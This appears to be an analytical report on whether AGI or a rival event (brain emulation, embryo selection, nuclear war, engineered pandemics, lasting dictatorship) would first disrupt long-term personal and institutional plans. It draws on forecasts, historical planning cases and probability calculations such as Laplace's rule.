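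All this assumes that emulations can do useful work, but the first ones may not be able to. Schons expects them to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which can learn whatever a human can, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. An employer could put a copy of an experienced engineer to work on the first day, but would have to educate a generic emulation first.

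This would slow things down, though possibly not by much. Someone would only have to educate one generic brain and then copy it. If that brain ran at twenty times normal speed, a twenty-year education would take one year.

### The world in *The Age of Em*

A reader of Shlegeris's talk offered Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) as a counterexample. The book is a forecast, not a plan, but a plan needs a description of the world reliable enough to act on, and the book could supply one.

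Hanson assumes that emulations, or "ems", arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and that many of them compete for work and can be copied with few limits.

Competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running one more copy. Ordinary humans can't live on so little, so they retire and live on what they own. Those who own nothing depend on charity or the state.

Most ems live in a few very dense cities. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, a message that takes a tenth of a second to cross the world seems to take more than a minute and a half. Fast ems who want to talk to each other therefore need to be close together. Their computers also need a lot of power and cooling.

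Most ems are also copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A busy em might copy herself to handle a task. When the task is done, the copy either ends or retires to a slower, cheaper life.

### Whether anyone could plan with it

Hanson has an advantage over people who forecast the world after AGI because his ems are human. They have human loyalties and dislike boredom, so a century of psychology still applies to them. Vinge's goldfish analogy is therefore not relevant here. Hanson's economics is also fairly robust, since a cheap substitute for workers should lower wages even if his details about cities are wrong.

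But the forecast depends heavily on who controls the copying. Hanson and Karnofsky start from much the same technology, but Hanson pictures a competitive market, while Karnofsky takes seriously a world in which a few people set rules that nobody can change. A government might forbid copying without a licence or set a minimum wage for emulations, and either would undo much of Hanson's argument about pay.

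Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, and the whole era to last only a year or two on an ordinary calendar before something else replaces it. Two years of monthly doublings would make the economy almost 17 million times larger. He says little about what comes next, so even if every chapter is right, the book extends an ordinary person's planning by only about two years.

The forecast can still support some decisions made before emulation arrives. In Hanson's forecast, wages collapse and humans live on investments, which they would need to have built up before then. A young person who found this convincing would want to save now, own more and rely less on a future salary. That plan requires no particular step after emulation arrives, but it works only if courts still enforce the property rights of people who think a thousand times more slowly than emulations.

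A more specific plan, like buying land where an em city will grow, depends on many more guesses. The buyer has to be right that there will be such cities, that this is a good site for one, that the law will let her keep the land, and that she can sell it within a year or two. Hanson's book therefore supports a few general preparations, but specific steps planned for after emulation fail, much as Shlegeris's test implies.

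### Choosing among embryos

Shlegeris counted human genetic engineering as a big deal only if it was "widespread and wildly powerful". He didn't say how widespread or powerful it had to be. He left genetic engineering out when he later ranked the alternatives to AGI, and said of its timing, "I don't want to talk about it right now".

The simplest method is to choose among embryos. A clinic fertilises several of a couple's eggs, lets the embryos grow for a few days and takes a few cells from each. It reads the DNA, adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait, and implants the embryo with the best score.

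Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise intelligence test scores. The average gain is

gain = s × k(n)

where n is the number of embryos, k(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations, and s is the spread of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos. They set s at 7.5 IQ points. That is about right if genes with simple additive effects explain half of the differences between people and the test captures all of those effects.

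No predictor comes close to that. If a predictor explains a fraction R² of the variation in the population, s is about 15 × √(R²/2), since siblings share half of the variation. The last column below uses an R² of 5 percent, a reasonable figure for predictors published in the late 2010s.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with s = 7.5 | Gain with R² = 5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
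| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

Even the figures in the last column are probably too high. Predictors tend to be less accurate between siblings than between strangers, because some of their accuracy comes from differences in family background, which siblings share. Many couples also end up with fewer than ten usable embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimates a realistic gain of about 2.5 IQ points, compared with an average difference of about 12 points between siblings.

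Companies have offered larger gains. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the American start-up Heliospect was telling couples to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, its predictor would have to explain more than 13 percent of the differences between people, and do so within families. That may be possible, because predictors improve as researchers collect more data. But a parent would struggle to notice six points, and a gain of that size isn't wildly powerful.

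### Many generations in a dish, or many edits at once

The gains could be much larger if scientists learn to make eggs and sperm from other cells. A laboratory could then pick the best embryo of ten, turn its cells into eggs and sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another selected embryo, and repeat. Each generation would take months instead of decades, and no child would be born until the end. Shulman and Bostrom estimate a gain of up to 65 IQ points from five rounds and up to 130 from ten, with diminishing returns. Nobody has ever scored anywhere near that high, so it is hard to say what such a gain would mean.

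Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs made from skin cells. Human eggs are proving harder to make. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made them shed about half their chromosomes. The team fertilised the resulting 82 eggs, but only about 9 percent grew for six days, and all the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it couldn't supply the large numbers that repeated selection needs.

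Editing an embryo could avoid the need to search for one that already has the desired variants. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (Nature, 2025), Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants in one embryo could in theory greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and diabetes. They noted predictions that such editing would become feasible within three decades.

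In a commentary Nature published with the paper, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing against disease unsafe and unproven. One problem is that geneticists often don't know which variant causes an effect and which ones just sit next to it on the chromosome, so an edit could change the wrong variant and do nothing. A variant that protects against one disease can also raise the risk of another, as Visscher and colleagues acknowledged in the paper. They also called their calculations speculative.

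Their paper was about disease, and most people's plans would still work in a world with far less heart disease. Pension funds would have to pay out for longer, but they would have decades of notice.

### Companies and laws

By 2025 several American companies were selling predictions about embryos. Nucleus Genomics began letting parents compare their embryos on predicted intelligence as well as disease. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for listed serious conditions.

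Gene editing of embryos is under much tighter control. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for creating them. Since late 2015 the United States Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

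Investors, however, were backing embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million that autumn to study whether it could be made safe, and Manhattan Genomics was recruiting scientists for similar work. Moratoria can expire and companies can move abroad, so the laws are better evidence about the next ten years than about the next forty. The laws do make widespread editing in the early 2030s very unlikely.

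### Twenty years of notice

Suppose all these problems disappear and a share *a* of parents use some powerful method every year from now on. Their first children are born next year. If people start work at 22 and retire at 65, the engineered share of the workforce after *t* years is

a × (t − 23) / 43

from year 23, when the first of them start work, to year 66. If every parent took part, the share would be 16 percent after thirty years and would reach half only after about 45. If a tenth of parents took part, it would be about 5 percent after 45 years. That would already be a big expansion, since only about one American birth in forty involves IVF at all.

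Averages understate the effect on science, which depends heavily on a few unusual people. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a method raised everyone's IQ by ten points, about 1 in 100 would score that high, seven times as many. If only a tenth of parents used it, the number of such people born each year would rise by about 60 percent. That many extra researchers could speed up technology noticeably, but they wouldn't start work until their twenties.

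A method that added 60 IQ points might have an effect sooner, because the children could be doing original mathematics at twelve, which would cut the delay by about half. This case best fits Shlegeris's condition, but it also has the least evidence that the method can work.

So most people's plans don't fail when genetic engineering becomes widespread. Someone who is thirty when the clinics become popular will be past fifty before she competes with any of the children for a job, and she can see how they do in exams before then. They won't disrupt her plans for her mortgage, her degree or most of her career. Under Shlegeris's wording, widespread adoption isn't a big deal for her, even if it leads to one a generation later.

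Some plans would change much sooner because people would act on the expectation alone, much as the owners of a resource use it faster when they expect an invention to replace it. A couple who meant to have a baby in 2034 might wait if a much better method was due in 2036, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might start paying for the procedure.

Very long plans are the most at risk. If a foundation sets the pass mark and eligible subjects today for a scholarship in the 2090s, it could find that every applicant passes and nobody studies those subjects any more. Its trustees would have decades to see this coming and would only need the power to change the terms.

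## Nuclear war and other catastrophes

A nuclear war could ruin a thirty-year plan in an afternoon, with far less warning than brain emulation or genetic engineering would give. Governments build nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone is trying to start a nuclear war. Shlegeris's test still covers such a war, because the test depends only on whether steps scheduled for after an event would work, regardless of whether anyone intended the event.

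In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris accepted any event that might "really screw up what the world looks like" as a candidate, and used a billion deaths as his rough measure.

The number of people an event kills is a poor guide to how much it damages plans. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, yet two Cambridge colleges founded in 1350 and 1352 still teach students. A billion deaths would be a very good reason to prevent an event, but we couldn't tell from the death toll alone whether a survivor's plans would still work.

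### From the explosions to the harvest

Most of the people who die in a nuclear war might be far from any explosion. Bombs dropped on cities start fires, which can merge into firestorms and push soot into the stratosphere. Rain can't wash the soot out at that height, so it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years, which cools the land and makes crops fail.

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated the effects of nuclear wars of several sizes. The first three rows below cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

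| Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat all the stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. In the smallest war, the calories from major crops fall by 7 percent, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90 percent. Shlegeris's threshold of a billion deaths falls between the first two rows, so some nuclear wars would meet his condition and others wouldn't.

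The amount of soot is the most disputed part of forecasts of cooling after a nuclear war. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly don't. Both groups largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would send it that high.

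Ross notes that the weapons laboratories stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear policy and that the university scientists were not politically neutral. That is a reason to check both sides' fire models, but we can't determine how high the smoke will rise from the scientists' affiliations or politics.

The famine figures could be too high or too low even if the soot estimates are right. The models leave out farmers switching to hardier crops, which would reduce deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

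The newest official assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, gives no number. It concludes that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to their effects on society. The committee criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of warheads, more than the world now has. Its own baseline is 2,000 warheads for a large war, less than half the number in the table's last row, and 150 for a regional war, which is more than in the first row.

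A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The last UN study of the subject came out in 1988.

Location matters a great deal, and planners can see this without waiting for the panel. In the largest war modeled, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people by the end of the second year. Australia does much better because its wheat would keep growing, though it would probably have to cope with a great many refugees. A family in Perth might therefore still need a plan for its savings after such a war.

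### The chance per year

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A sample of the American public said 10 percent.

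A chance P over n years corresponds to a constant yearly chance of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Over twenty years, this comes to about 0.26 percent a year for the experts, 0.05 percent for the superforecasters and 0.5 percent for the public.

Ten million deaths is far fewer than the billion in Shlegeris's condition. Williams and colleagues also describe a 2022 forecasting tournament with a closer threshold, a nuclear war that would reduce the human population by at least a tenth. The median forecasts for 2050 work out to 0.12 percent a year for the experts, who numbered only twelve, and 0.06 percent for superforecasters.

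Some well-informed people give much higher numbers. The physicist David Gross, quoted in Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, thinks a 2 percent chance of nuclear war each year is more likely than the 1 percent he attributes to Cold War estimates. He says this gives an expected lifetime of about 35 years, but that is the time by which the chance of a war reaches one half. The average wait would be 50 years. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) correctly calls the figure a half-life and gives it as 34 years.

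Medians also hide enormous disagreement. For Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters considered imaginary crises in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving up each step of a ladder:

- 100 more people die.
- The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
- It uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
- The United States uses one.
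- The adversary strikes an American state.

For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of reaching the top step differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

Much of this spread comes from multiplication. If every step has a 10 percent chance, a crisis reaches the top once in 100,000 times, and if every step has a 1 percent chance, once in 10 billion. Two people who differ by a factor of ten about each step therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 about the result. The participants were estimating the risk from a particular crisis, so the spread doesn't carry over directly to the yearly figures, but it is still a good reason to distrust any precise yearly figure, including Gross's.

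There is little evidence to settle the argument, because nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. In 2005 the median expert in a survey for Senator Richard Lugar gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that was the likelier outcome even according to the forecast. Shlegeris thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely, mainly because countries had held the weapons for so long without fighting one.

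The effect of nuclear risk on an ordinary plan depends heavily on which estimate is right. If a war would make the plan worthless, a risk of 0.12 percent a year reduces the value of a payoff due in thirty years by about 4 percent, while Gross's 2 percent reduces it by about 45 percent. On the experts' estimates, nuclear war would be a big deal in Shlegeris's sense, but the risk would give hardly anyone a reason to avoid a thirty-year mortgage.

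### Kahn's case for recovery

Governments did plan for the aftermath of nuclear war, so the historical record offers a partial test of whether anyone can plan past such an event. The best-known advocate of this planning was Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, disputed the common belief that an all-out war would destroy both sides whatever anybody did. He thought it would be a limited catastrophe, though in some ways an unprecedented one, and that preparation was worth paying for if it could reduce the damage.

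In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn suggested that the American economy might take a year to recover if 2 million people died, ten years if 20 million died and a century if 160 million died. He expected the small towns and countryside to rebuild the big cities.

One of his more specific proposals was for survivors to grade food by how radioactive it was and keep the cleanest for children and pregnant women. People over forty or fifty would probably die of something else before they got cancer, so they could eat food too contaminated for younger people.

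Shlegeris's test rules out this kind of later step, but the step isn't obviously a bad one. It relies on only a few guesses, mainly that survivors would have working radiation meters and someone to enforce the rules.

Kahn's estimates of recovery time rely on many assumptions. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called a large nuclear exchange a calamity without precedent in human history, but didn't rule out recovery. It judged that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, but only if they could organise themselves. Kahn could count the factories outside the big cities, but he had no comparable way to estimate whether survivors would cooperate.

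Kahn also left out the cooling from burning cities, which nobody had thought of when he wrote. Scientists began to model it only in the early 1980s. If the 2022 estimates are right, the famine after a large war would kill about fifteen times as many people as the bombs. A ten-year plan to rebuild Chicago is no use if there is almost nothing to eat in year three. If the weapons laboratories are right about the soot, the omission matters much less. Either way, he couldn't have allowed for the problem, however careful he was, and this is better evidence for Shlegeris's test than any mistake in Kahn's arithmetic.

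### Banknotes, biscuits and change-of-address cards

Officials planned for recovery in detail. The Federal Reserve stored several billion dollars in banknotes in a bunker at Mount Pony, Virginia, to resupply the eastern United States. The government stocked public shelters with biscuits and sweets, enough for about 700 calories a day for two weeks. President Eisenhower secretly gave several private citizens authority to run parts of the economy after an attack, and chose the president of the broadcaster CBS to run communications. The Post Office had emergency change-of-address cards.

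Congress had its own bunker under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia about 250 miles from Washington. By the time builders finished it in 1962, a Soviet missile could reach Washington in about half an hour, so members would have needed to leave hours before anyone knew an attack was coming.

The most ambitious plan was crisis relocation, which officials developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Well over a hundred million people would leave the cities over several days and stay in small towns until the danger passed. A Cato Institute critique argued that planners had greatly understated the damage nuclear war would do to a complex industrial society, and questioned whether relocation was viable.

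In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called many plans like these "fantasy documents", meaning plans for events that nobody has enough knowledge or experience to handle. Planners filled the gap with comparisons, for instance by likening a nuclear evacuation to a hurricane evacuation. But people fleeing a hurricane can usually reach a part of the country that still functions, and return home within weeks. Clarke thought the plans mainly served to persuade the public, and often the organisations themselves, that the danger was under control. He didn't think the planners were necessarily lying.

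Nobody has had to carry out a nuclear recovery plan, so Clarke could judge these plans only by how people made them. But oil companies in Alaska had to use their detailed plan for a large spill, another of his cases, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. The main response barge was out of service and took more than twelve hours to arrive. The companies still existed and had plenty of money, but they had no experience of cleaning up a spill that big in those waters.

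Clarke's criticism applies more strongly to some plans than to others. The change-of-address cards would have been useful only if there were still addresses, postal workers and somebody to keep track of millions of moves. The biscuits would have been useful as long as people in a shelter were hungry, although many had gone rancid by the 1970s.

### Planning for peace in 1944

In July 1944, during the Second World War, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to plan the postwar world economy. In three weeks they agreed to create the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to countries that ran short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which would lend for reconstruction and development. Both came into existence in December 1945 and still operate. The comparison with nuclear planning is this report's own.

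The delegates could learn from the failures that followed the First World War, though people disagreed about the lessons. Governments had struggled with debts, then devalued their currencies against one another and put up trade barriers. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, had worked for the Treasury at the 1919 peace conference and resigned over the terms. Kahn had no comparable precedent, although he could study how bombed German and Japanese cities recovered.

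The delegates could also expect their governments to survive. Fighting had barely touched the American mainland, and Germany was retreating on two fronts. Keynes and his American counterpart, Harry Dexter White, had begun their drafts in 1941 and 1942, when victory was much less certain, but their plans needed to work only if the Allies won. A plan for recovering from a nuclear war, by contrast, has to work after the country's capital has been hit.

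The conference mostly left behind organisations with staff, money and the power to change course. Its more specific arrangements were less durable. Britain let holders of pounds exchange them freely for dollars in 1947 and had to stop after about five weeks. The United States ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, and the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed soon afterwards. The World Bank made its first loans to rebuild Europe, then turned to poorer countries when American aid took over that job. This record fits Shlegeris's second wording rather well, because the institutions outlasted many of the specific steps.

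Bretton Woods is also an example chosen with hindsight, because it succeeded. Negotiators designed an International Trade Organization soon after the war, but it never opened because the US Congress wouldn't approve it. Henry Morgenthau, who chaired the Bretton Woods conference, proposed a plan to strip Germany of its heavy industry, but the Allies largely abandoned it.

Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. The oil spill suggests that experience matters a lot, because the companies in Alaska had money and surviving institutions, yet their plan still failed. The delegates at Bretton Woods knew what kind of trouble to expect, and they left people in place to deal with trouble they didn't expect.

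### Feeding people without sunlight

A few researchers are now making plans that would be useful only after a catastrophe. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit, studies how to produce food when crops fail around the world. Its ideas include growing seaweed, making sugar from wood fibre in converted paper mills, and raising edible bacteria on natural gas. Most stored food would run out in the first year, so new production would have to start within months.

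The 1815 eruption of the volcano Tambora in Indonesia is a small precedent. The following summer was so cold in New England that crops failed. Farmers sold animals they couldn't feed, and people ate fish they had thought unfit to eat.

Better distribution could do as much as new foods. In the 2022 model, a war with 500 weapons of 100 kilotons leaves 2.5 billion people without food. But there would be just enough for everyone if countries shared food equally, households wasted none and people ate all the grain that now goes to animals. Even these measures wouldn't be enough in the largest war modeled. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but governments could agree in advance to keep some trade going.

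Read literally, Shlegeris's wording rules out this work, because the factories would switch to emergency food after the war. That seems like the wrong result. His examples are plans that the event would interrupt, like a degree or a career, whereas an emergency food plan is meant for the world after the war. If there is a 1 percent chance of a war that threatens 2 billion people with starvation, and research would allow an extra 1 percent of them to eat, the research would save 200,000 lives on average. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a plan can be worth a lot even if it will almost certainly never be used.

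A food plan could still turn into another fantasy document. A plan to convert a paper mill, for example, is only a guess until somebody has converted one and timed the work. Researchers can do that now, and they can also grow seaweed in cold, dim water and feed it to people. Food planners can therefore rehearse much of the response to a failed harvest, which the planners Clarke studied couldn't do for most of a nuclear war.

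### Engineered pandemics

Shlegeris ranked biological risks as the most likely rivals to AGI. An engineered pandemic is one that someone starts with a germ designed to spread more easily or kill more people than natural germs do.

Covid-19 gives some idea of how plans hold up in a much milder pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. It ruined many plans for 2020, including weddings, trips and restaurant openings. But most people with a five-year plan to earn a degree or buy a house could resume it, because the universities and banks were still there.

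A pandemic that killed a billion people, about one in eight, would also leave buildings and farmland intact. It would do the most damage to plans that need particular people. If a project depends on ten specialists and each has a seven-in-eight chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is about 26 percent. A plan that needs any ten competent people would do much better. But if so many workers died or stayed at home that power and food supplies failed, even that plan could suffer badly, because survivors would face some of the problems that Kahn underestimated.

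### A dictatorship that lasts

Shlegeris also listed "sketchy dystopias". He pointed out that no evil empire has ever had immortal rulers, perfect surveillance, mind reading and reliable lie detection, and he saw no particular technical reason why one couldn't. He thought these technologies might all be much easier to build than AGI.

Such a regime could ruin its opponents' plans without killing anyone or closing any banks. Suppose a group intends to organise quietly for ten years and then win power when the ruler dies. Reliable lie detection would expose the group, and if the ruler didn't age, the group would never get its chance. Even if the group foresaw all this, the government would stop its plan and any replacement.

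A stable dictatorship would be a big deal for people who want to change how they are governed, but it might make long plans easier for people who don't. A loyal tax inspector, for example, might be able to predict her job, her pension and her future bosses better than she can today.

Past dictatorships give some reason to doubt that surveillance alone would be enough. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers for 16 million people, and the regime still collapsed in 1989. It knew a great deal about its opponents, but the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops, and officials in Leipzig decided not to fire on the crowds. Software could do the informers' work far more cheaply, but a ruler who wanted to stay in power forever would also need guards who never refused an order.

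## Which event comes first, and whether AGI outranks the rest

A pandemic, a nuclear war, a lasting dictatorship, brain emulation and AGI could each ruin the same thirty-year plan, and Shlegeris's argument depended on AGI arriving first. Statisticians call such events competing risks. Causes of death are a common example. Someone who dies of a heart attack at sixty can't die of cancer at seventy, so a town with a lot of heart disease may record few cancer deaths even if cancer is as dangerous there as anywhere else.

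Suppose that every event has a constant hazard rate and that Λ is the sum of all the rates. The chance that nothing has happened by year t is e^(−Λt). For event A to come first in year t, nothing can have happened before then, and A must then happen, which has a probability of about λₐ × e^(−Λt). Adding this up over all future years gives

chance that A comes first = λₐ / Λ

and adding it up over only the next T years gives

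chance that A comes first, and within T years = (λₐ / Λ) × (1 − e^(−ΛT))

For illustration, if the rate is 3 percent a year for AGI, 1 percent for nuclear war, and 1 percent for everything else combined, AGI has a 60 percent chance of coming first. The chance that at least one of these events happens within 20 years is 63 percent, and the chance that AGI happens within 20 years and before the rest is 60 percent of that, or 38 percent. If AGI were the only possible event, its chance within 20 years would be 45 percent. The 7-point difference is the chance that AGI would have arrived within 20 years but another event came first.

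If all the rates are divided by ten, AGI still has a 60 percent chance of coming first, but the average wait for the first event grows from 20 years to 200. A planner needs to know both the odds and the wait, so Shlegeris claimed both that AGI would come next and that it would come fairly soon.

### The ranking from 2020

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris ranked the events that seemed most likely to prove him wrong about AGI being next. He ranked biological risks highest. Stable dystopias, nuclear or great-power war, and whole-brain emulation tied for second, followed by climate change, then supervolcanoes and asteroids.

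He put natural disasters last because only a couple in the Earth's history would have killed everyone. That argument doesn't work for climate change, which people cause, so he relied on his impression that experts thought it quite unlikely to do damage on the scale of a global catastrophe.

Most of the audience's other suggestions were versions of something already under discussion. One person had read that a government with nuclear fusion could upset the balance of power and trigger a war, and Shlegeris counted this as a war risk. Another asked about a proof that P = NP, which could mean that computers can quickly find the answer to any puzzle whose answer they can quickly check. Shlegeris thought a fast enough method would be "pretty close to AGI", because it could find the best program for any task with a score, but that such a method was very unlikely to exist. He worried about brain-computer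 interfaces mainly because they might enable mind control or lie detection, which would help a dictator.

He put AGI ahead of all of these mainly because so many people are trying to build it, often professionally, while very few have the job of working out how to kill everyone with a germ. He found it hard to imagine a world where nobody tried to build very capable AI, but he could easily imagine one where no brilliant person devoted their life to a bioweapon.

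This argument is good for deliberate pandemics but weaker for the other rivals. A laboratory could release a dangerous germ by accident, and a crisis could turn into a nuclear war that neither side wanted. Plenty of capable people already build surveillance systems for governments. The number of people working towards an event also matters less if only a few are needed to cause it. AGI seems to take a whole industry, but one small group might be able to start a pandemic.

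Shlegeris put the chance of AGI within 50 years at about 70 percent, and the chance that it would both arrive by then and be the next big deal at about 60 percent. If the yearly risks are constant, these figures imply about 2.4 percent a year for AGI and 0.8 percent a year for all other big deals combined, or about a one-in-three chance that at least one of those other events happens within 50 years. If 0.8 percent is too low for pandemics, wars, dictatorships and emulation together, then his 60 percent is too high.

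The 50-year limit reflects how far ahead he thought research could usefully aim. In the comments, he said that many safety researchers disagreed with him because they hoped to do good by building a strong research community, which could still exist in 50 years, when particular results would be out of date. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought the limit was too generous. He argued that even 20 or 30 years was a problem, because someone in 2010 trying to describe the AI of 2020 would mostly have said things of little use to people trying to make it safe.

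### Laplace's rule

Shlegeris also offered a calculation, which uses Laplace's rule of succession. He told the audience to imagine that every year people try to build AGI, God draws a ball from an urn. A white ball means they get it and a black ball means they don't. Nobody knows what share of the balls is white, so the calculation starts by treating every share from none to all as equally likely. After n black balls in a row,

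chance of white on the next draw = 1 / (n + 2)

chance of at least one white in the next m draws = m / (n + m + 1)

He counted 60 years of attempts, starting from the first AI conference, which he dated to 1960. (It took place at Dartmouth College in 1956, but the four-year difference hardly matters.) The chance of AGI is then 1 in 62 for the next year and 50/111, or 45 percent, for the next 50 years, though he gave the 50-year figure as about 40 percent.

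Later an audience member asked Shlegeris why he wasn't worried about a nuclear war that killed AI researchers and slowed the field down. He replied that war seemed unlikely and cited the same rule, since countries had held nuclear weapons for 80 years without a nuclear war. He didn't calculate the probability, but by this report's calculation, the rule gives a 50/131, or 38 percent, chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years. Using the true figure of about 74 years raises the chance to 40 percent.

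The rule gives 45 percent for the event he thought would come next and about 40 percent for one he called "reasonably unlikely". The two figures are close because the rule uses only the number of years without a success.

The events get different estimated dates only if someone counts something other than years. Shlegeris suggested drawing a ball for every year that one researcher spends on AI. Under the rule, AGI then has an even chance of arriving by the time the total effort so far has doubled. If that effort doubles every ten years, the wait is ten years, close to the median he gave for this version. The version he found most convincing counted talented 18-year-olds who set out to build AGI. He guessed that there were ten times as many as a decade earlier.

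Someone could do the same for nuclear war by counting warheads. The world has far fewer than it had in the 1980s, so the estimated chance of war would fall. AGI would then rank well ahead of nuclear war, but only because of the choice of what to count.

An audience member objected that one draw per year was arbitrary, and that God might draw a ball every second. Shlegeris correctly replied that this made no real difference. Drawing every second raises the 50-year chance of AGI from 45.0 to 45.5 percent.

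A commenter called omernev made better objections under *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, including that the starting assumption determines the answer. Treating every share of white balls as equally likely gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year anyone tried to build it. The real dispute is between people who think AGI has a serious chance of arriving within 50 years and people who put that chance below one in a thousand, and 60 observations are too few to overcome a starting assumption like that.

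This objection can greatly reduce the estimated chance of AGI. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AGI is impossible and that the urn works as Shlegeris described. Sixty failures in a row are certain if AGI is impossible, but have only a 1 in 61 chance if the urn model is right. After 60 years without AGI, this person would give it less than a 1 percent chance of arriving in the next 50.

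The other objection was that the rule ignores what the event is. When an audience member asked how the argument was different for anything else, Shlegeris brought up the risk of summoning a demon next year. He said that people had been trying for about 5,000 years, so the rule makes the chance small. Omernev imagined a new demon that people had tried to summon for only one year. The rule gives it a 96 percent chance of appearing within 50 years but gives demons in general only about 1 percent, which is inconsistent because the new one is also a demon. Another commenter, EdoArad, wasn't sure he understood the objection about the starting assumption but definitely agreed with this one.

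Shlegeris defended the rule as a way to limit how wrong people can be. If someone puts the chance of nuclear war with China within three years at 50 percent, when the rule gives less than 4 percent, they ought to explain what is so different about these three years. That is a reasonable use of the rule, but choosing between AGI and nuclear war as the next big deal requires evidence about AI and about war.

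### Forecasts for AGI in 2026

Much more evidence about AI exists now than in 2020, but forecasters still disagree by decades.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This is close to Shlegeris's cheap AGI. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, and their median date was 2047.

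The experts' forecasts imply that AGI is as likely as not by the late 2050s. Their 2050 date is earlier because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. With that chance included, the probability of AGI is roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. By 2070, when Shlegeris's 50 years run out, the experts' figure would be a little over 60 percent, not far from his 70 percent.

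The same experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040. This is higher than the chance they gave AGI by then, so some of them apparently expect AI to become that important before it can do every desk job.

The panel has underestimated AI progress on smaller questions. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time would be 3.4 hours long. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took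 between six and 18.

Some other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. In mid-2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

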